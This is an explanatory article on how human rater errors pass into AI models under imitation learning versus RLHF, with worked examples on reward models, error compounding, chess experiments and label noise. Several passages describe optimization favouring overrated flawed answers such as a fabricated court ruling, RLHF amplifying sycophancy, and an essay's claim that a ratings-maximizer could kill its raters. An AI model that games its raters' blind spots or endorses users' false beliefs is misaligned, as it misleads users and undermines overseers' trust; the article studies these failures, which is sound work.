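# Imitating Human Judgments versus Optimizing for Them: How the Errors Differ

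## Human judgments as examples to copy and as scores to maximize

AI developers use human judgment in two main ways. In imitation learning, people supply examples of the desired behavior, such as written answers to questions, and a model learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Both methods pass human mistakes on to the model, but in different proportions. A model that copies a person faithfully makes mistakes about as often as the person did. Optimizing for people's ratings removes the mistakes that raters notice and can make the ones they miss more common.

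Many AI systems learn by imitation. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exception he named was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Companies have since come to use reinforcement learning routinely to train chatbots, through RLHF.

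### Demonstrators and raters

A demonstrator writes answers that serve as training examples, while a rater scores or compares answers that a model produced. One person can do both jobs, but mistakes in each affect the model differently. A demonstrator's mistake is a bad answer, such as one with a wrong date or a bug in a program. It becomes part of the training data, and a model that copies the data well will make mistakes of that sort about as often as they occur there. A rater's mistake is a wrong score, which can rank an existing bad answer above a good one. The damage then depends on how strongly training optimizes for high scores.

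Developers employ raters because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2026) gives this as a core reason why comparison data works so well in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add, in a statistical survey with the same main title, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct response for a demonstrator to write. A rater can therefore reject mistakes that the same person would have made as a demonstrator, so optimizing for ratings can produce a model better than its demonstrators.

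A comparison carries little information, though. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence or so about checking the latest sources. The rater rightly preferred the second answer, but it was also longer and more courteous, and the label does not show whether correctness, length or courtesy decided the choice. Lambert also notes that every answer in a comparison may be wrong, in which case the label marks only the less bad one.

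The standard pipeline uses human judgments first as examples to imitate and then as scores to optimize. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with its InstructGPT models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired labelers demonstrated the desired behavior, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those demonstrations and then collected rankings of model outputs. Lambert puts the quantities at roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for learning what raters prefer, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes have many more rounds, but he reports that models trained with RLHF still always begin with imitation, so optimization starts from a model that already has any mistakes introduced by imitation.

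Developers no longer always rely on people for demonstrations or scores. Lambert writes that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, while leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a rater's opinion. The problems with raters apply to the many tasks that a program can't check.

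### Random and systematic mistakes

A random mistake differs each time. For example, a rater might misread a line or be tired, and another rater, or the same one a day later, would have given a different score. A systematic mistake recurs on the same kind of answer. According to the magazine Discover, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the first kind noise, meaning variation in how people judge the same problem, and the second kind bias.

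Collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias. Suppose that a flawed answer deserves a score of 0, that raters give it 2 on average, and that single ratings scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of m independent ratings then has a standard deviation of 1/√m. With 100 ratings that is 0.1, so the developers have a precise estimate of the raters' average, which is still 2 points too high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to RLHF. Influences on raters average out as the dataset grows if they are independent and centered on a stable preference, but a lasting shift in one direction remains, even when the raters work independently. The paper proposes to test the hypothesis that stressful working conditions cause such a shift, though the statistical argument holds whatever the cause.

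Raters often disagree. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters had given news summaries for OpenAI. In 371 cases, at least two raters had scored the same summary. Their scores for factual accuracy were identical in 68.5% of these cases and differed by more than one point in 22.6%. They agreed exactly on overall quality much less often.

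Some of the differences were stable habits, with certain raters consistently lenient and others severe. Severity is a systematic error, but a fairly mild one, because a rater who marks everything down by a point still ranks the answers in the same order. It does distort results when different raters score different models. Systematic errors are more dangerous when they depend on the kind of answer. The 2024 paper *Human feedback is not gold standard* explains that annotators look for shortcuts, and fluency takes less effort to judge than factual accuracy, so they tend to base their scores on fluency. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, along with a tendency for longer answers to look more helpful. Checking whether raters agree with one another won't catch these errors, because if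 none of them looks up the facts, they will agree on the wrong score.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict the errors. It goes on to argue that a system that perfectly maximized those ratings would kill the people giving them. That second claim concerns very powerful machines and needs much more support than the premise about raters. The premise is modest, but it is enough to show that imitating human judgments and optimizing for them can lead to different results.

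AI models now do much of the rating. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and that AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. If that is right, the cheaper ratings contain more systematic errors, which averaging cannot remove.

### Policies, reward models and KL divergence

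A policy is the probability distribution over answers that a model gives for a prompt. For a prompt x and an answer y, the usual notation is

π(y | x), where the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

A chatbot that answers the same question differently on different occasions is drawing from such a distribution.

The base policy, written π₀, is the policy before optimization. It usually comes from imitation, and if the imitation went well, then

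π₀(y | x) ≈ d(y | x),

where d(y | x) is how often the demonstrators would give answer y to prompt x.

A reward model is a second model, which developers train on human ratings to predict the score a rater would give:

r(x, y) ≈ the average score from raters for answer y to prompt x.

Raters cannot read every answer that a training run generates, so the reward model's predictions stand in for them.

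KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it depends on their order. Take a demonstrator who gives sound answers 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%, and a policy that gives them 99% and 1% of the time. Then

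KL(demonstrator‖policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.144,

KL(policy‖demonstrator) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.071.

If the policy never gives a flawed answer, KL(demonstrator‖policy) is infinite, because the demonstrator sometimes does, while KL(policy‖demonstrator) is only about 0.105. When a policy is meant to match a target distribution, KL(target‖policy) is called the forward KL and KL(policy‖target) the reverse KL. Forward KL is large when the policy misses something the target does, and reverse KL is large when the policy often does something the target rarely does.

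### One prompt and three kinds of answer

A small invented example makes it possible to follow individual mistakes through each method. For one prompt, the base policy gives three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of the base policy's answers | Rater's score | Flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 1 | No |
| Plainly bad | 9% | 0 | Yes |
| Overrated | 1% | 2 | Yes |

A prompt might ask how courts have treated a legal question. A sound answer summarizes the law correctly, and a plainly bad one is off topic. An overrated answer is flawed but scores higher than the sound ones. It might cite a nonexistent ruling in confident legal prose, and the rater does not look it up.

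The true error rate is 10%, since the plainly bad and the overrated answers are both flawed. By most standards the rater is good, judging 99 answers in 100 correctly and catching nine mistakes out of ten. But the rater's one error is systematic. The rater would give the invented ruling a 2 again tomorrow, and so would colleagues with the same habits. That is also the highest score any of the answers gets, so a policy that gave only overrated answers would average 2, compared with 1 for a policy that gave only sound ones.

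In real cases, quality comes in degrees, scores are noisy, and a rater may prefer the flawed answer only slightly. The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces the rater's scores exactly, but a real one adds its own mistakes.

Two policies with the same 10% error rate can affect users differently. People who judge as the rater does will notice and discard plainly bad answers, but they will believe overrated ones. An error profile therefore records which mistakes a policy makes, how often it makes each of them, and how those frequencies change as optimization gets stronger. The base policy's profile starts at 9% plainly bad and 1% overrated.

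Optimization strength is how strongly a method favors high scores. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score, so strength rises with n. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy, and strength rises as they lower β. Behavior cloning, the plain form of imitation, uses supervised training to match a policy to the demonstrators' answers and has no such setting. Better cloning only makes the policy more like the demonstrators, including in their mistakes.

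Cloning a demonstrator with this error profile leaves the 9% and the 1% roughly unchanged. Best-of-n selection nearly eliminates the 9% but multiplies the 1%. Reinforcement learning also reduces the 9% and increases the 1%, though β limits how far the 1% can grow.

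## Behavior cloning: copying a person's answers and error rate

Behavior cloning adjusts a model until it gives the demonstrators' answers a high probability. A language model predicts an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so we can treat an answer as a single unit in the mathematics.

For each example the model incurs a penalty of −ln π(y | x), where y is the answer the demonstrator gave. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave that answer a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty over all the answers that demonstrators give to a prompt is the cross-entropy:

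L(π) = −Σ d(y | x) ln π(y | x).

Adding and subtracting Σ d(y | x) ln d(y | x) splits this into two parts:

L(π) = −Σ d(y | x) ln d(y | x) + KL(d‖π).

The sum in this second formula is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, a measure of how varied they are. It does not contain π, so training cannot change it and can only reduce the forward KL. The forward KL reaches its minimum of zero when π(y | x) = d(y | x) for every answer, so the ideal clone copies the demonstrators' distribution exactly.

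In the example with 90% sound, 9% plainly bad and 1% overrated answers, an exact copy has a cross-entropy of about 0.358. A more accurate policy, with 99% sound, 0.9% plainly bad and 0.1% overrated answers, has a worse cross-entropy of about 0.502. Cloning would push this policy back toward a 10% error rate, because the penalty depends on how often demonstrators gave an answer, not on whether the answer was right.

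Sampling from the exact copy reproduces the demonstrators' 10% error rate and the share of each kind of mistake. A real clone only approximates this. If the training data contain 1,000 answers to prompts of this kind, about 10 will be overrated, give or take 3, so the clone might give overrated answers 0.7% or 1.3% of the time instead of 1%. Chance can move this rate in either direction, but the method doesn't systematically raise it. A model too limited to match its demonstrators also adds new errors.

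### Why a clone does not beat its best demonstrator

Training data usually come from many people, some more accurate than others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a clone can outperform everyone it learned from. In their model, k experts answer prompts, and each prompt goes to an expert chosen at random. If expert i has the answer distribution fᵢ, the ideal clone is the average of these distributions:

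π(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Let R be the average quality of someone's answers, for instance with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a flawed one. Averaging the distributions also averages the quality, so

R(π) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, together with its proof. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so some expert is always at least as good as the clone. With three demonstrators who err on 5%, 10% and 15% of answers, the clone errs on 10%, which is better than the weakest demonstrator but worse than the strongest.

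The proof assumes that the clone samples answers with exactly the probabilities it learned and that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. Both assumptions often fail in practice.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Developers can change how a model samples without retraining it. The usual setting is the temperature, τ, which in its standard form reshapes the distribution as follows:

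π_τ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1/τ).

At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the clone's probabilities stay as they are. Below 1, common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely, and as τ approaches zero the clone always gives its most likely answer. Because its probabilities reflect how many demonstrators gave each answer, this is the answer that the most demonstrators gave, even if fewer than half of them gave it.

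Whether voting helps depends on how the mistakes are distributed. The error rates below are for three invented prompts:

| Demonstrators' answers | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sound, 9% plainly bad, 1% overrated | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 40% right, 60% giving the same wrong answer | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% split evenly among six wrong answers | 60% | 27% | 0% |

On the prompt from the running example, a low temperature removes every mistake. The invented court ruling and the off-topic answers both disappear because they are rare, even though a rater would have liked the ruling. Optimizing for ratings, by contrast, favors an answer for its score.

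The other two prompts have the same error rate at τ = 1, but near τ = 0 the clone gets one right and the other wrong. When people make independent mistakes, their wrong answers tend to differ, so the correct answer is the most common one even though only 40% of people give it. When 60% of demonstrators share a misconception, it becomes the clone's only answer. Adding demonstrators who share the misconception doesn't help, just as adding raters doesn't remove a bias they have in common. A low temperature also eliminates correct answers that few people know.

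The overall error rate can hide this change. Suppose 60% of demonstrators make the same mistake on 10 prompts out of 100, and demonstrators make scattered mistakes 5% of the time on the other 90. Their overall error rate is 10.5%. A clone sampled near temperature zero has almost the same error rate, 10%, but it is always wrong on those 10 prompts and always right on the other 90.

Voting works best for short answers. Chatbots apply the temperature to each token, so in a long answer each vote is over the next token rather than the whole answer.

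### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They used a database of about one billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They used these games to train several small language models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in a game's written record. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

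To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. They had separately measured these levels' Lichess ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature.

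The researchers' explanation is that weak players' blunders vary more. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, so voting recovers the better moves. They suggest that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way, because the two more often differ in something that all 1500 players get wrong. In support, they found that players' choices of move varied less as the rating cap rose, in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games from each dataset. The explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because this comparison covers only three datasets and mainly openings and endgames. Most positions in the middle of a game occur just once.

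Results from the 1000 model suggest that most of the benefit of a lower temperature came from a few critical positions. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The crowd's favorite move still usually differed from Stockfish's, although a second-best move can also be good.

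### Three ways to outperform the demonstrators

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a clone can do better than any one of its sources. In "skill denoising", voting removes scattered mistakes. In "skill selection", the clone learns each subject mainly from people who know it. In "skill generalization", it combines knowledge that is spread across several people. To study these, the researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each held a mixture of true and false beliefs about them. They trained language models on paragraphs these experts wrote.

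In the denoising experiment, each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. About 20 votes out of 100 were enough for a correct answer to win, because the wrong votes were spread across many different names. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, in line with Proposition 1.

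Real experts share misconceptions, and voting does not remove those. Selection can help if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each err on 5% of questions in their own field and 40% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the answers in their own field. A clone's error rate in either field is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, the lawyer or the doctor alone would get 22.5% wrong. The clone beats both even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 does not apply because the lawyer and the doctor are not equally likely to answer each question. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for this, which is that the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. Formally, the difference in the quality of their answers multiplied by the difference in how often they answer must be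 positive when averaged over prompts. In the simulations, models trained on enough experts who wrote mainly within their expertise became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Generalization was harder. The test questions required two facts that different experts knew, such as where a person was born and what the capital of that country is. The model answered 34% correctly without writing out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Writing out the step raised accuracy above 60%, but it also turned the problem back into selection, since some expert knew the answer to each half.

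A clone's accuracy therefore depends on the average demonstrator, who wrote the data, and how developers sample from it. But none of these methods reliably corrects a mistake that most writers on a subject share.

### Small error rates on long tasks

An error rate that is acceptable for one answer can be ruinous over a long task. Suppose a task has T steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. The probability of failure is then

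1 − (1 − ε)^T.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

By the same formula, a model has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

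This calculation also applies to people. A person who makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps fails 63.4% of 100-step tasks, and an exact copy of that person fails equally often. People who notice and repair their mistakes fail less often than the formula predicts, and so would an exact copy of them. Cloning adds a problem when the copy is inexact, because small deviations can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

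A model that learns to drive by copying a careful driver has few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the driver stays in the lane. If the model drifts a little, it encounters views it has had little practice with, makes larger mistakes and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

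The reasoning is short. Let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator's action in a situation the demonstrator would encounter, and let each bad step cost 1. In the worst case, the clone never recovers after its first departure, so a departure at the first step spoils T steps, one at the second step spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

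which is of order εT². With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this is about 5 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.1.

### When compounding is avoidable

One remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the clone reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The clone acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and developers retrain it on all the data collected so far. If ε is now the clone's error rate in situations it reaches itself, its extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward. When recovery is easy, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

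*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert for help during training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) identifies conditions under which ordinary cloning, trained with the cross-entropy loss, is enough. The number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance doesn't grow with the length of the task if the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and if the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is.

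The argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Training on complete demonstrations keeps this probability low over the whole task. The older worst case applied to policies that have to learn each step separately.

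If rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to task length when the expert acts predictably, but can grow with the square of the length when the expert's behavior varies. Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they kept the total reward on a fixed scale, the gap between clone and expert did not widen on longer tasks. Simplified experiments with language generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

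Errors are amplified again when the model cannot represent the demonstrator. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that next-token prediction can then multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to sequence length. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, reduced this factor to the square root of sequence length for a simple class of models.

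The problem can be worse for robots because their actions, such as the force on a joint, vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a simple, smooth clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. For discrete actions such as tokens, the error grows at most polynomially. Using more varied demonstrations and having the robot commit to several actions at a time both help.

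### How language models behave on long tasks

Language models can become less accurate as they accumulate mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, a model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

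The error rate per turn also rose during a run. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. With a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more mistakes they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They suggest this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason at length before answering, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, were largely unaffected.

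On realistic tasks, it is harder to tell how the error rate changes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports.

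Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the question. Even if every task has a constant failure rate, agents tend to fail early on the hard ones, so the tasks they are still working on later are mostly easier, and the average failure rate appears to decline. A direct test is to compare the same steps in a short and a long version of a task. In four such experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps the two versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too low to use in the formula for long ones.

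## From human ratings to a learned score: which mistakes survive

A reward model learns to imitate raters, much as a behavior-cloned policy learns to imitate a demonstrator. Its scores therefore reflect the raters' mistakes as well as its own errors, even before best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning optimizes for those scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually ask raters which of two answers is better, so they need a way to turn choices into scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

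P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

With equal scores, raters choose each answer half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. Solving for the gap gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln [P(y beats y′) / (1 − P(y beats y′))].

If raters choose one answer over another 731 times in 1,000, its score should be ln(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1 higher than the other's. In the running example, the sound answer scores 1 and the invented court ruling scores 2, so raters choose the ruling 73% of the time.

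When scores are learned from comparisons, only the differences between them affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A rater's severity therefore cancels out within each comparison, but it can distort a score learned from numerical ratings. In simulations from *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), raters whose marks were consistently up to 2 points too high or too low damaged a learned score more than raters whose marks varied randomly.

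For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty of

−ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

This is the cross-entropy loss from behavior cloning, applied to a choice between two options. As with cloning, the ideal model copies the raters exactly, so if they choose an answer 73% of the time, it predicts 73%, whether or not the raters are right.

Raters choose the sound answer over the invented ruling 27% of the time, but when their choices are turned into scores, the ruling always has the higher one. Picking the answer with the higher score is like sampling a clone near temperature zero, where the majority's choice replaces all others.

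### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

Suppose raters slip at random, so that each label has a probability ε of pointing the wrong way. If they would choose y over y′ with probability p when careful, the recorded labels favor y with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

a formula that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use in *When Human Preferences Flip*. The distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = 25%, every preference moves halfway toward an even split:

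| Careful raters choose the better answer | Score gap | Share of labels after 25% flips | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

The better answer is still expected to win most comparisons as long as ε is below 50%, and more data makes its lead easier to detect. If 11 raters compare the pair with a 90% preference and a quarter of their labels flip, the majority favors the worse answer 7.8% of the time, up from 0.03% without flips. With 101 raters at the same flip rate, this happens less than once in 50,000 trials. Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison so often, but a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

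A flip rate of 25% is plausible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement rates of 73% and 76% from earlier projects, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives 63% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. If two raters would agree when careful, but each independently flips the label with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Agreement of 73% then implies a flip rate of 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. These estimates are probably too high, because some disagreements reflect real differences in taste. Noise also varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF and below 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labeled dataset.

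Experiments broadly support the formula. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets after flipping some of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. Wu found that the average score gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The formula predicts that the gap halves when 19% of labels are flipped for pairs with a 90% preference and 25% for near ties.

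Noise still lowers accuracy when data is limited. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so this amounts to flipping roughly 25% of all labels. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

How much the shrinkage matters depends on how developers use the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that choosing among sampled answers requires only the right order, not accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, so smaller gaps weaken the training.

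Random noise in the labels can also strengthen a reward model's bias toward longer answers. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were flipped, which left them with no information about quality.

### Systematic mistakes become part of the score

Raters' 73% preference for the invented ruling is a systematic error, so more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain. With 100 comparisons between the ruling and the sound answer, the estimated score gap is 1, give or take 0.23. With 10,000, the margin narrows to 0.02. Random flips at a rate of 25% shrink the gap to 0.47 but leave the ruling ahead.

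Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. This test cannot expose a bias that the held-back labels share with the training labels. A reward model that ranks the invented ruling first matches 73% of the held-back labels, so it scores higher than a more accurate model that ranks the sound answer first and matches only 27%.

Errors in the software that prepares labels can go unnoticed too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, that people found only when they inspected the data by hand months after its release. The corrected ratings favored a different answer in nearly half of the examples.

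Even a mild preference for a superficial feature can have a large effect on rankings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else differed between the answers, a score learned from these choices would give structure a bonus of 0.64 and jargon a bonus of 0.18. Even the smaller bonus would rank the answer with jargon higher in every otherwise equal pair.

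To isolate such features, the researchers rewrote answers to add one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each pair. They compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges. Across five features, including length and flattery, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% on structure, which people also liked. The models therefore matched some human preferences closely but favored other features much more than people did.

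Many real mistakes are partly systematic, and they are more likely for some pairs than for others. Xu and colleagues let the flip probability ε depend on the answers, since long answers, for example, are harder to judge. Where ε exceeds 50%, the factor 1 − 2ε turns negative and the ranking reverses. They flipped labels according to features of the answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy on a clean test set from 98.9% to 58.6%. Estimating each pair's flip probability and correcting for it restored accuracy to 98.8%. The correction worked because it used answer length, a feature the researchers had picked that helped predict the mistakes.

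Wu compared patterns of mistakes directly by flipping 30% of labels in two ways. Flipping the clearest comparisons caused a small reward model to reverse its ranking on 23% of pairs. Flipping the closest ones raised this to 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Raters are also likely to err most on close comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful work shifts raters' judgments. They describe two ways distressing material might influence comparisons: raters may also label violent or abusive content for safety projects, or the prompts whose answers they compare may concern abuse or self-harm. They predict that raters under sustained strain will favor immediate, unconditional validation over answers that redirect the user sooner.

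In their model, a fraction f of judgments come from raters in this state, which raises their probability of choosing a validating answer by δ. The average probability across the dataset therefore rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, and the validating answer gains ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 in score. Shared conditions also make raters less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgments are only as precise as those of about 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. These numbers are illustrative.

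### The mixed-pair bias statistic

A flawed kind of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average score than sound answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief, and worked out when a bias in raters' choices raises the average score. In one of their example prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. The model can endorse the guess or correct it.

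A mixed pair contains one agreeing and one correcting answer. Only these comparisons directly show whether raters favor agreement, so the authors define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

B = average of ln [P(agreeing beats correcting) / P(correcting beats agreeing)],

taken over mixed pairs from the base policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each logarithm is the score gap for that pair. B therefore equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, a difference the authors call the mean reward gap, Δ. This leads to their Theorem 4: if the model can fit raters' preferences exactly and has unlimited data, Δ is positive if and only if B is. A positive gap matters because even weak optimization then makes agreement more common, as the same paper proves.

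Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a positive B, because the logarithm gives lopsided defeats a lot of weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are polished and beat a correction 60% of the time, while 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but

B = 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%. Although the average is negative, the polished agreeing answers still score 0.41 above the corrections, so strong optimization, which selects for the highest scores, could favor them.

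Theorem 5 covers reward models that fit imperfectly. Let e be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' probabilities and the model's. If all these probabilities lie between c and 1 − c, then

Δ ≥ B − e / [c(1 − c)].

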